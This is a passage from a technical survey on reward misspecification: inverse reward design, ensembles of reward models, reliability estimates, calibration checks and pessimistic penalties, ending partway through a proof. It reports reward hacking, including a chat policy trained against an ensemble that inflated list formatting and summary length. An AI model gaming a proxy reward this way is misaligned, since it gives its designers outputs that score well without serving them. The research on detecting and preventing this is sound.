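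The harder versions had no indicator for lava. Each terrain produced a noisy reading of 50 numbers, and the researchers built the proxy reward in two ways. For the *raw observations* version, they fitted a linear function to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains, so that it gave about +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the *classifier features* version, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned the same rewards to the labels.

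With raw observations, inverse reward design did about as well as it had with ready-made indicators, even though nobody had told the robot that lava existed. With classifier features, the robot touched lava more often under every method. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell on the map as a target. The inference also had less information, because it worked from terrain that the classifier had already labelled. A builder who can choose should therefore run the inference on raw observations rather than labels.

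The result is evidence that the robot avoided lava, but the share of runs in which it touched lava doesn't measure how much of its job it still did. A robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly.

### Worst cases and reference points

An appendix to the paper deals with two choices that affect the robot's behaviour at least as much as the inference does. A planner can find the single reward that is worst for the whole route, or it can take the worst reward separately at every step:

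$$\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s\in\xi} \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s).$$

Suppose the direct route now crosses four dirt cells, one lava cell and one ice cell, and the evidence leaves two possibilities: lava has a reward of −5 and ice 0, or ice has a reward of −5 and lava 0. If the planner takes the worst case over the whole route, the direct route scores −9, which beats the detour's −10. If it takes the worst case at each step, it subtracts 5 for both the lava and the ice, scores the direct route at −14 and takes the detour, even though neither possibility makes both terrains bad.

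Taking the minimum per step was substantially more robust in the researchers' tests than taking it per route, although it looks excessive. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited number of samples from its posterior. If each of three new terrains is bad in one out of ten sampled rewards, independently, only one sample in 1,000 has all three bad. A per-route planner needs that rare sample to account for the full danger, whereas a per-step planner needs only one bad sample for each terrain, which 50 samples will nearly always include.

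The other choice is where to set the zero point. Suppose a programmer codes the lava feature as the number of lava cells *avoided* instead of the number crossed. The direct route avoids none and the detour avoids two, with each avoided cell worth 5, 1 or 0 depending on the reward. The direct route then scores −4 under all three rewards, and the detour scores 0, −8 or −10. The gap between the routes is the same as before under every reward. But the worst case is −4 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so the cautious planner drives through the lava.

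Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such recoding leaves their posterior unchanged, so the fault lies entirely in the planning. Worst-case planning compares scores across different rewards, and those scores have no common zero unless someone supplies one. They tried three:

- *The starting state.* The robot fixes the value of its initial state at zero under every reward, and tends to stay put when it is very uncertain.
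- *Training behaviour.* The robot subtracts the value of the average feature counts from training, and falls back on doing what it would have done there.
- *Other routes.* The robot subtracts a measure of how much reward is available on the map as a whole.

Training behaviour worked best as the baseline. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the best baseline to vary with the situation. Measuring against the starting state has the same weakness as the "stop where you are" baseline, which is dangerous on a motorway.

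### Neural reward models in place of hand-made features

Lavaland's rewards were linear in features that somebody had chosen. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, removed that requirement, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues published a journal version in 2025. They trained 2,000 neural reward models on the same familiar data, each from a different random starting point. As in the bandit experiment, disagreement among the networks serves as the measure of uncertainty, so the collection stands in for a posterior. (The next section takes up such ensembles as general estimators of reliability.)

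Their planner repeatedly draws $N$ of these models and improves its policy against the $k$ under which that policy does worst. With $k=N$, it maximises the average, and with $k=1$ and a large $N$, it comes close to planning for the worst case. In the lava example, if the planner drew exactly the three rewards in the table, the direct route would score −14 with $k=1$, −10 with $k=2$ (a tie with the detour) and −8 with $k=3$.

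In one task, the agent saw handwritten digits and earned 1 point for naming each correctly and nothing for a mistake. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing. An agent with a single reward model asked for help less than 2% of the time. The 1-of-20 agent asked 89% of the time when it planned for each picture separately, while still naming familiar digits correctly at least 96% of the time. When shown letters, it asked 68% of the time, and when it didn't ask, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as an "o" or an "s". Nobody had told the agent that asking was safe, but its networks all predicted 0.25 for that action, while their predictions for the other ten differed.

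When the same agent planned for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help only 29% of the time. This is again the choice between per-step and per-route worst cases, because a reward model that is bad on average over 10,000 pictures gives a much milder worst case than the worst model for one picture.

A small driving game required planning over many steps. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. Agents that planned for the average of the reward models' predictions nearly always drove at full speed. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the reward models also applied the penalty for ditch collisions to collisions on the road.

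These planners stored a separate entry for every state and assumed the agent knew how its actions would change the world. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, moved to a game with more than $10^{18}$ states, in which a robot waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid but receives feedback in only half the room. A single reward model extrapolated well to ordinary plants in the other half. The researchers also tested cacti there, with a one-point penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, and its data gave it no way to tell the good extrapolation from the bad one.

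They then trained 500 reward models on a room that included cacti and tested the robot on five new kinds of plant. The single-model robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered familiar plants in the half with feedback. The 1-of-10 robot watered that new kind about 80% less. It also watered familiar plants 16 to 29% more often, so its caution was selective. However, nearly all of the benefit came from that one kind of plant, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 8 waterings. The single-model robot rarely watered the other four kinds.

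### Asking the designer

When several rewards fit the training, an agent can also ask its designer to choose between rewards. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that a designer's finished reward shows only which behaviour she considers best in training. In their example, the designer, Alice, wants an agent to buy cheap flights, and would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, a penalty on stops is enough to make the agent pick the right flight, so she never adds one for overnight flights. Their method shows her two flawed rewards, one that buys a $6 overnight flight and one that buys an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the agent learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight, which it could not have learned from her finished reward.

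The method picks each question for its expected information gain,

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r^*)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If two true rewards are equally likely and would lead Alice to give opposite answers for certain, the question is worth 1 bit. If she would be torn between the options whichever reward was true, her answer is just as unpredictable, but the second term is also 1 bit and the question is worth nothing. That is also what happens to questions about lava on a lava-free map, because two rewards that differ only on lava produce identical routes. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training.

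The method was tested on a flight-buying task with 20 features and on a 10-by-10 grid. After as few as five questions, each with a small set of options, the agent did better in new environments than one using ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing them by information gain helped further. A program played Alice and made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed, which real designers won't do.

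*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) aims to handle features that appear only after deployment by collecting deployment environments in batches and asking a simulated human about each batch before the next. In the best run, on 12-by-12 grids, one question was enough to identify the true reward, while about 50 questions on a single map came close but never fully identified it. The simulated human had to answer that one question separately in each of ten environments, so the saving is smaller than it looks. When new features appeared with each batch, the agent needed about 40 answers. However, its feature list had included them from the start, set to zero, whereas a robot that meets lava for the first time may have no entry for it.

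*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also asks people about behaviour directly. It starts from a hand-written proxy reward and has people compare the behaviour of an agent that optimises it with that of a policy supplied in advance. The method then corrects the proxy only where its score was wrongly high. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this did substantially better than learning a reward from comparisons alone.

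### Limits and larger tests

Inverse reward design can find the true reward only if its prior includes a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue colour values. Probably no weighted sum of these values would penalise lava and reward targets correctly, in which case no amount of inference would help. Their model of the designer, Alice, also assumes that her errors are independent, but a designer who forgets lava on one map is likely to forget it on all of them.

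Caution also makes the robot miss good surprises. Suppose the two unfamiliar cells are worth −5, +5 or +20 each. The direct route now averages more than 9, but its worst case is still −14, so the worst-case planner takes the detour and misses cells that may be worth +20 each. In an extreme form of this, which Liampas calls *blindness to success*, the agent stays near its starting point and ignores its goal.

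No test of inverse reward design itself at a larger scale than these games seems to have appeared since 2025. The closest recent experiment is in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), where a simulated car plans a route from a fixed dataset with few or no observations of a hazard. A planner that used a set of plausible models avoided the short route before it had seen any crash. An equally risk-averse planner that used only the best-fitting model was unsafe for as long as the hazard was under-observed. This is useful evidence that risk aversion needs to be combined with inference about which models are plausible, but the task is still set on a grid.

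*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model, Google's small Gemma 2B, on mathematics problems with rewards from an ensemble of noisy judges. Its method was more robust than taking the lowest judge's score or subtracting a standard deviation. However, the method spreads the policy's choices over the plausible rewards in proportion to their weight, so a robot using it on the lava map would take the direct route two times in three. Noise in the judges is also a different problem from terrain that nobody has judged. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer in spirit because it trains a policy against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, but it doesn't infer that set of proxies from the designer's training environments.

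### Signs that the inference has failed

The most misleading failure is a posterior that is confident but wrong. Mindermann and colleagues deliberately produced one by giving the designer a true reward with interactions between features while the inference assumed a linear reward. The agent became nearly certain of its answer but still performed badly in new environments. Anyone checking only the posterior's entropy would have thought the inference had succeeded, so entropy has to be compared with performance in environments not used for the inference.

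Confidence about something absent from training is especially suspect. If the training map had no lava but the posterior on lava's reward weight is much narrower than the prior, the extra certainty must come from an assumption or a bug.

A planner can also have the opposite problem and fail to become more cautious when its settings are changed to make it so. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained their reward models on only 1% of the digits, about 600 images, lowering $k$ no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The models had too little data to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward. A builder can check for this problem by lowering $k$ on inputs known to be unfamiliar. Requests for help should rise there and stay rare on familiar inputs. If they rise everywhere, or the robot never leaves its starting cell, the planner is too pessimistic or has a bad reference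 point. A quick way to test the reference point is to shift every feature by a constant, which shouldn't change the chosen route.

A builder can't test on lava before deployment, but can withhold a terrain the designers understand. For instance, the builder could remove all the grass from the training map, repeat the inference, and check whether the remaining rewards disagree about grass. If those rewards agree and are wrong, as the single reward model was about cacti, they will probably be wrong about lava too.

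## Estimating the proxy's reliability in each state

When the rewards that fit the training data disagree about a state, the proxy's score for that state is doubtful. A *reliability estimate* is a number for each state that indicates how far the agent can trust the proxy's score there. Designers often have only one accuracy figure for the proxy, averaged over the cases they tested. Suppose one table in 100 in the robot's test homes holds a puzzle, and the proxy gets every comparison at those tables wrong and 99% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but in a home where half the tables hold puzzles, its accuracy is just under 50%.

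### What a single figure hides

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, studied this problem with a distance between reward functions. Two rewards can look different and still lead to the same behaviour, so the method first removes differences that never affect the best policy. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows), and defines the distance as

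$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1.

To test the limits of their measure, the researchers built a reward for a maze that was identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way "mirage" state, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, who never went near the mirage. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from an agent that moved at random, which made the mirage reward look better than a competently learned one at 0.036. It rose to 0.40 only with a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which reached the mirage often enough to reveal the difference. Agents trained on the mirage reward scored −30 on average, compared with about −5.5 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one.

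Watching a trained agent can also fail to reveal errors in the learned reward. In another of Gleave and colleagues' examples, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward prefers A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and passes every test. If A is out of reach in deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

The researchers also prove that an agent with the wrong reward function $\hat R$ loses at most

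$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R^*\rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true reward. The factor $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common in the behaviour of the best policies as in the test. If those policies reach a transition that the test left out, no finite $K$ will do, which is the same failure as an infinite coverage coefficient. The limit is loose even with perfect coverage, since at $\gamma=0.9$ and $K=1$ it is 160 times the distance multiplied by the size of the reward.

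### The width of a linear estimate

The most direct reliability estimate measures how much relevant data the proxy had. Let $\phi$ be a list of $d$ numbers, or features, that describes a state and an action, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. From the training cases $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, the designer computes

$$\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \text{width}(\phi) = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

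The matrix $\Lambda$ adds up the evidence about each combination of features, and the ridge term $\lambda I$ represents the designer's assumptions before seeing any data. If the noise in each observed reward has variance 1 and each weight has a prior variance of $1/\lambda$, the width is the posterior standard deviation of the reward.

In the simplest case, each type of state has its own feature, equal to 1 for that type and 0 for all others. With $\lambda=1$, the entry in $\Lambda$ for a type with $n$ examples is $n+1$, so the width is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. The width is therefore 1 for a type with no examples, 0.5 for a type with 3 and 0.1 for a type with 99.

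The calculation needs a $d$-by-$d$ matrix and roughly $d^2$ multiplications per state, which takes little compute for a few hundred features. However, the formula uses only the features of the training cases, not their labels, so the width would be the same if half the labels were wrong or if the true reward were not a weighted sum.

Comparisons require a small change. *RewardUQ* (2026), a side-by-side test of uncertainty methods for reward models, builds the matrix from the *difference* between the features of the two options in each pair. If people compare a mug with a plate 99 times and $\lambda=1$, the width for the mug alone is still 0.71, while the width for the difference between them is 0.10. This follows from the fact that comparisons determine only differences between scores. A designer who learns rewards from comparisons should therefore calculate the width for the difference between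 an action and a baseline, such as leaving the object where it is, and should make sure that people have judged pairs that include the baseline. (The full formula also weights each pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the choice. A toss-up counts for 0.25 and a choice predicted with 99% confidence for 0.01. The researchers dropped these weights to keep the computation practical.)

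The width is only as good as the features. Say that mugs have the features $(1,0)$ and plates $(0,1)$, and that the training data contain 99 of each. The robot then meets its first jigsaw piece, and its vision system, which has no feature for jigsaws, codes it as $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are 100, so the width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{100}+\frac{0.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.07.$$

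This is lower than the 0.1 for a mug or a plate, although the robot has never seen a jigsaw piece. The arithmetic is correct for a weighted sum. If a jigsaw piece really were worth the average of a mug and a plate, the errors in the two weights would partly cancel. The piece would have had a width of 1 if it had a third feature of its own. Lavaland's classifier caused a similar problem with lava.

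### Bayesian last layers and reward distributions

Neural networks compute their own features. A *Bayesian last layer* treats the numbers that a trained network produces just before its output as $\phi$ and applies the width formula to the final layer of weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this after ordinary training, for a final layer of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model, so $\Lambda$ has about 262,000 entries and takes up roughly a megabyte. It uses a *Laplace approximation*, which places a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights and makes it wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. The method ignores uncertainty about the frozen features, so if the network places a jigsaw piece halfway between a mug and a plate, the estimate will be as wrong as before.

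The choice of frozen network matters a great deal. *RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian last layer with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, on base models of between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The two methods that fine-tuned whole networks were tested only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they needed. The score used to rank the methods favours being confident and right and penalises being confident and wrong. A method counts as confident when its intervals around the two options' rewards do not overlap. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. Methods that kept the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. When it was a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the methods that fine-tuned the network. *RewardUQ* scored the estimates on a benchmark of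 comparisons and did not test what happens when a policy optimises against them.

A reward model can also output a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes work that learns such distributions with quantile regression, which fits chosen percentiles of the reward. The output can show that half of all families want toys left out and half want them put away, a split that a mean and a standard deviation would not reveal.

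The spread of such a distribution may reflect only disagreement among people, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Training does not require the distribution to widen for objects missing from the training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty within one model, using a random internal representation for ambiguity in people's preferences and random final-layer weights for the model's lack of data. Better labels also help. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training turns 51% and 99% preferences into the same label, "the first is better", and recommend keeping the original proportions.

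### Disagreement within an ensemble

The bandit and digit experiments measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. Reliability estimates usually measure this disagreement as the standard deviation of the members' scores. The members can differ in their training data as well as their random starting points. A full ensemble of $K$ models takes $K$ times as much compute as a single model, for both training and scoring. Versions that need less compute share one network and train only separate output layers or small add-on modules. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs a single network several times with random parts of it switched off.

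Small ensembles give noisy estimates. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ members at $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 71% for five members. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members.

The members' scores also need a common zero. If one member scores two recordings 3 and 1 and an equivalent member scores them 13 and 11, their scores for the first recording have a standard deviation of about 7, which is unrelated to missing data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, and *RewardUQ* does the same.

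Tests of whether the spread predicts error have given mixed results. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained a model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and checked whether members disagreed more where the ensemble was more wrong. The rank correlation was 0.36 at best, even though the ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated overall. Using disagreement to choose new cases to label also worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained language model.

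The more recent *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) selected the cases that each method rated least uncertain. With dropout, ensembles and intervals sized on held-out data, these cases generally had smaller errors than randomly selected ones, but the advantage varied with the dataset and the measure of error. So these estimates contain some information, but a designer can't assume that a method that worked on one dataset will work on the next.

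### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretrained networks with five fine-tuning runs each. On new examples similar to their training data, the models' accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time. This disagreement indicated uncertainty that was not apparent from the accuracy figures. Ensembles built from different pretrained networks also did better than ensembles built from one.

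Using an ensemble did not prevent every error. When the researchers trained a chat assistant against the ensemble's average, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member overrated the same features, so the members disagreed too little to reveal the problem. The researchers argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expected dropout to have the same weakness.

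Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Write the error of member $j$ as $e_j = c + u_j$, where all $J$ members share $c$ and each has its own independent $u_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the average score and disagreement is the variance of the scores across members. The shared error $c$ does not appear in the second formula. Take five members with $\mathrm{Var}(c)=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=0.1$. The average score has an error variance of 1.02, and the disagreement is 0.08. If instead $\mathrm{Var}(c)=0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=1$, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble disagrees ten times as much, yet its average is far more accurate.

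If errors have equal variances and an average correlation of $\rho$, $J$ ensemble members are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In an audit of reward models from several families, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5. Adding members without limit at the same correlation would raise this only to 1.8. These figures may be slightly too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, and they prove that random noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error that all the members share. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, which found that nine language-model judges provided about two effective votes, and two 2025 studies that found correlated failures across large model families.

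Selecting answers to school mathematics problems by the average of five models, instead of by a single one, still raised the share of correct selections by about 3 percentage points. This is modest evidence from a hard case, since the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 6 points and the language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

### Distance from the training data

Agreement among models doesn't show that a case is familiar, so a designer can measure familiarity directly. The simplest way is to store the features of the training cases and find the distance from a new case to the nearest one. Another is to fit a probability density to the training features and check how low it is at the new case. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended research on estimates that explicitly represent distance from the labelled data.

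The features for mugs, plates and the jigsaw piece show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Object | Times seen | Width | Distance to nearest training case | Distance to training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (1, 0) | 99 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Plate (0, 1) | 99 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Jigsaw piece (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0 |

The nearest-case distance flags the jigsaw piece, which the width does not. A single normal distribution fitted to the same data does worse than the width because it peaks exactly where the jigsaw piece is, so it would rate the one object the robot has never seen as the most typical. A mixture of two narrower distributions, one for mugs and one for plates, would avoid this.

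Nearest-case distance requires storing past cases and searching them for each new one. It assumes that cases with similar features have similar true rewards, which can fail in either direction. If the network codes the jigsaw piece as $(1,0)$, the piece looks as familiar as a mug. A red mug may lie far from all the white ones even though its colour has no bearing on where it belongs. Distance therefore measures how unusual a case is for the network and gives only indirect evidence about the proxy's error. The later choice of an alarm threshold depends on how closely distance is related to that error.

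### Disagreement between the base policy and the proxy

When the policy starts as a pretrained language model, another comparison needs no extra training. The base model gives each possible answer a probability, and the proxy gives it a score. A designer can put these on a common scale and subtract them to get a conflict score for each answer, or compare how the base model and the proxy rank all the answers to a question. The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the share of pairs of answers that they put in opposite orders. If the base model ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the proxy ranks them D, A, B, C, they disagree about three of the six pairs, so the distance is 0.5.

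Strong conflict between the proxy and the base model may mean that neither has enough data on a question, which makes it a good question to put to people. But the proxy is meant to change the base model's behaviour, so strong conflict can also occur when the proxy correctly penalises bad behaviour. Low conflict is only weak evidence that the proxy is reliable, because both models may have the same gap. The conflict score is more useful for deciding where to collect labels than for measuring error.

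The reliability of the probabilities also depends on which version of the policy supplies them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that post-training made the match much worse. This is unsurprising, because training against a reward raises the odds of whichever answer scores better. If a base model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and training multiplies the odds of the first by seven, the first answer's probability rises to 94% with no new evidence that it is correct.

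A model's probabilities can be badly calibrated and still useful for ranking. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when its probability is 0.99 and 60% of the time when it is 0.90. Both probabilities are too high, but the model is still right more often at the higher one. Plaut and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024 for chat models on multiple-choice questions, most clearly for the more accurate models. A designer can therefore use the probabilities to sort cases by doubt, but needs labelled data to convert them into error rates. Gleave and Irving caution that a language model's probabilities are predictions of the next piece of text and become unreliable outside the domain of the training data, which affects any use of them.

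### Checking calibration by region

A reliability estimate needs testing before an agent uses it. The usual test sorts predictions into bins and compares the average predicted probability in each bin, $\bar p_m$, with the observed frequency $f_m$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - \bar p_m\rvert.$$

The calibration error can be zero overall even when the proxy is badly miscalibrated in one region. Suppose a proxy predicts people's choices with 90% confidence in each of 1,000 comparisons. It is right in 95% of the 900 comparisons that involve dishes and 45% of the 100 that involve puzzles. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so the calibration error for this confidence bin is zero, although its confidence for puzzles is 45 percentage points too high.

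The designer should therefore divide the cases into regions before looking at the results, for instance by object type, data source or size of the reliability estimate, and run the test separately in each. Gleave and Irving did a version of this when they plotted calibration separately for Reddit posts, which their training data covered, and for 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which it did not. At least some of the cases should also come from the optimised policy, because those are the cases the agent will rely on.

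Estimates are imprecise for small regions, which contain few labels. If the true accuracy is 45%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 labels but 16 with 10 labels, so 10 labels would reveal only a gross miscalibration. Even 30 labels without a single mistake are consistent with an error rate as high as about 10%.

Intervals need a second check, and *RewardUQ* tests whether the average upper bound in each bin falls below the observed frequency or the average lower bound lies above it. A method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would pass this test but be useless, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often each method is both confident and right. The most informative check for a reliability estimate is whether errors grow as estimated reliability falls, both within each region and across regions.

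None of this is possible without labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this for ensembles with a substitution. If every member overrates jigsaw pieces by 5 points, the scores are the same as they would be if the members were right and jigsaw pieces were worth 5 points more. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases, however many members the ensemble has. The designer needs outside evidence of quality, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks answers.

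Additional reward models are a poor substitute for that evidence. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank answers in opposite orders. They also devised a method that uses two independent signals of quality to bound the errors that remain after averaging. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the bounds were too loose to use, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise result would take about 100,000 pairs.

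If the robot's designers can find homes with puzzles, they will learn more about the estimate from a few dozen labels collected there than from any number of extra ensemble members. For objects that don't exist yet, the estimate is an extrapolation. The designers can guard against false confidence there by giving anything they can't compare with labelled cases the same width as a type with no examples, which is 1 in the example above.

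## Lowering uncertain proxy scores during optimisation

Once an agent has estimated how reliable each option's proxy score is, it can lower the doubtful scores before comparing the options. It then maximises the adjusted score, or *effective reward*, instead of the raw proxy.

Suppose the table-clearing robot has two options. The proxy gives option A a score of 3.0 with an uncertainty of 1, and option B a score of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The uncertainties are standard deviations. The simplest rule subtracts a multiple $k$ of the uncertainty $\sigma$ from the score $\mu$:

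$$\tilde r = \mu - k\sigma.$$

With no penalty, the robot chooses A. The two options tie when $3.0 - k = 2.0 - 0.1k$, which gives $k = 1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. The robot chooses B at any higher weight.

Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, $\tilde r = \mu - \lambda\sigma^2$. The robot now switches at $\lambda = 1/0.99 \approx 1.01$, but this weight depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every score by ten would lower it to 0.10, while the switch under the first rule would stay at 1.11. A variance weight tuned for one reward model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

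An agent with an ensemble can also take the lowest score that any member gives. The size of the ensemble then acts as the weight on uncertainty. For normally distributed scores, the figures for the optimiser's curse apply in reverse, so the minimum averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members and 1.54 below with ten. With three members, the average minimum is 2.15 for A and 1.92 for B, so the rule tends to favour A. With ten, it is 1.46 for A and 1.85 for B, so the rule tends to favour B.

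### One formula for several rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the ensemble rules from a single principle. Let $p$ be the distribution of rewards that the evidence supports for an option. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}.$$

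Setting the derivative to zero gives the adversary's best choice, $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting $Q^*$ back in gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Statisticians call this approach *distributionally robust optimisation*. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary's changes are penalised so heavily that it makes almost none, and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the effective reward falls to the lowest score in the ensemble. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The robot then switches from A to B when $\beta$ drops below about 0.5.

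The rule $\mu - k\sigma$ comes from the same game if the adversary has a fixed divergence budget $\rho$ instead of a penalty on divergence. For a normal distribution, this gives $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$, so a weight of $k = 1.11$ corresponds to a budget of about 0.62.

The exact formula and the variance rule can give different results when an ensemble is split. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten members, eight of which score a response highly while two flag it. If the eight score it 4 and the two score it −1, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4.

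| Price $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenters from 20% to 97%. At $\beta = 0.25$, the variance rule gives −5, although no member scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few members. With so few members, the exact formula is also too high on average.

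Designers get pessimistic scores only if they choose to guard against an adversary. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation, which treats a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal, leads to the same formula with both minus signs changed to plus. At $\beta = 1$, that version raises A's score to 3.5. They report no experiments on how well guarding against an adversary works.

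### What a valid penalty guarantees

The main theoretical case for pessimism comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try new actions. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) assume that, with high probability, the penalty $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the error in the agent's estimate for every state and action.

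For a single decision, the argument takes one line. Let $\hat r$ be the estimated reward, $r$ the true reward, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the action with the highest $\hat r - \Gamma$. Then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The first and last steps hold because the penalty covers the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised score. The agent therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$, however unreliable the other estimates are. For an agent that maximises the raw score, the same reasoning only bounds the loss by $\Gamma(a^*) + \Gamma(\hat a)$. Because of the optimiser's curse, the second term may be the largest uncertainty in the data.

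For a sequence of $H$ decisions, Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts the penalty, and keeps the result within the range of totals that are possible. Let $\iota_h$ be the amount by which this lowered value falls short of the correct calculation at step $h$. The loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$ then splits exactly into three parts:

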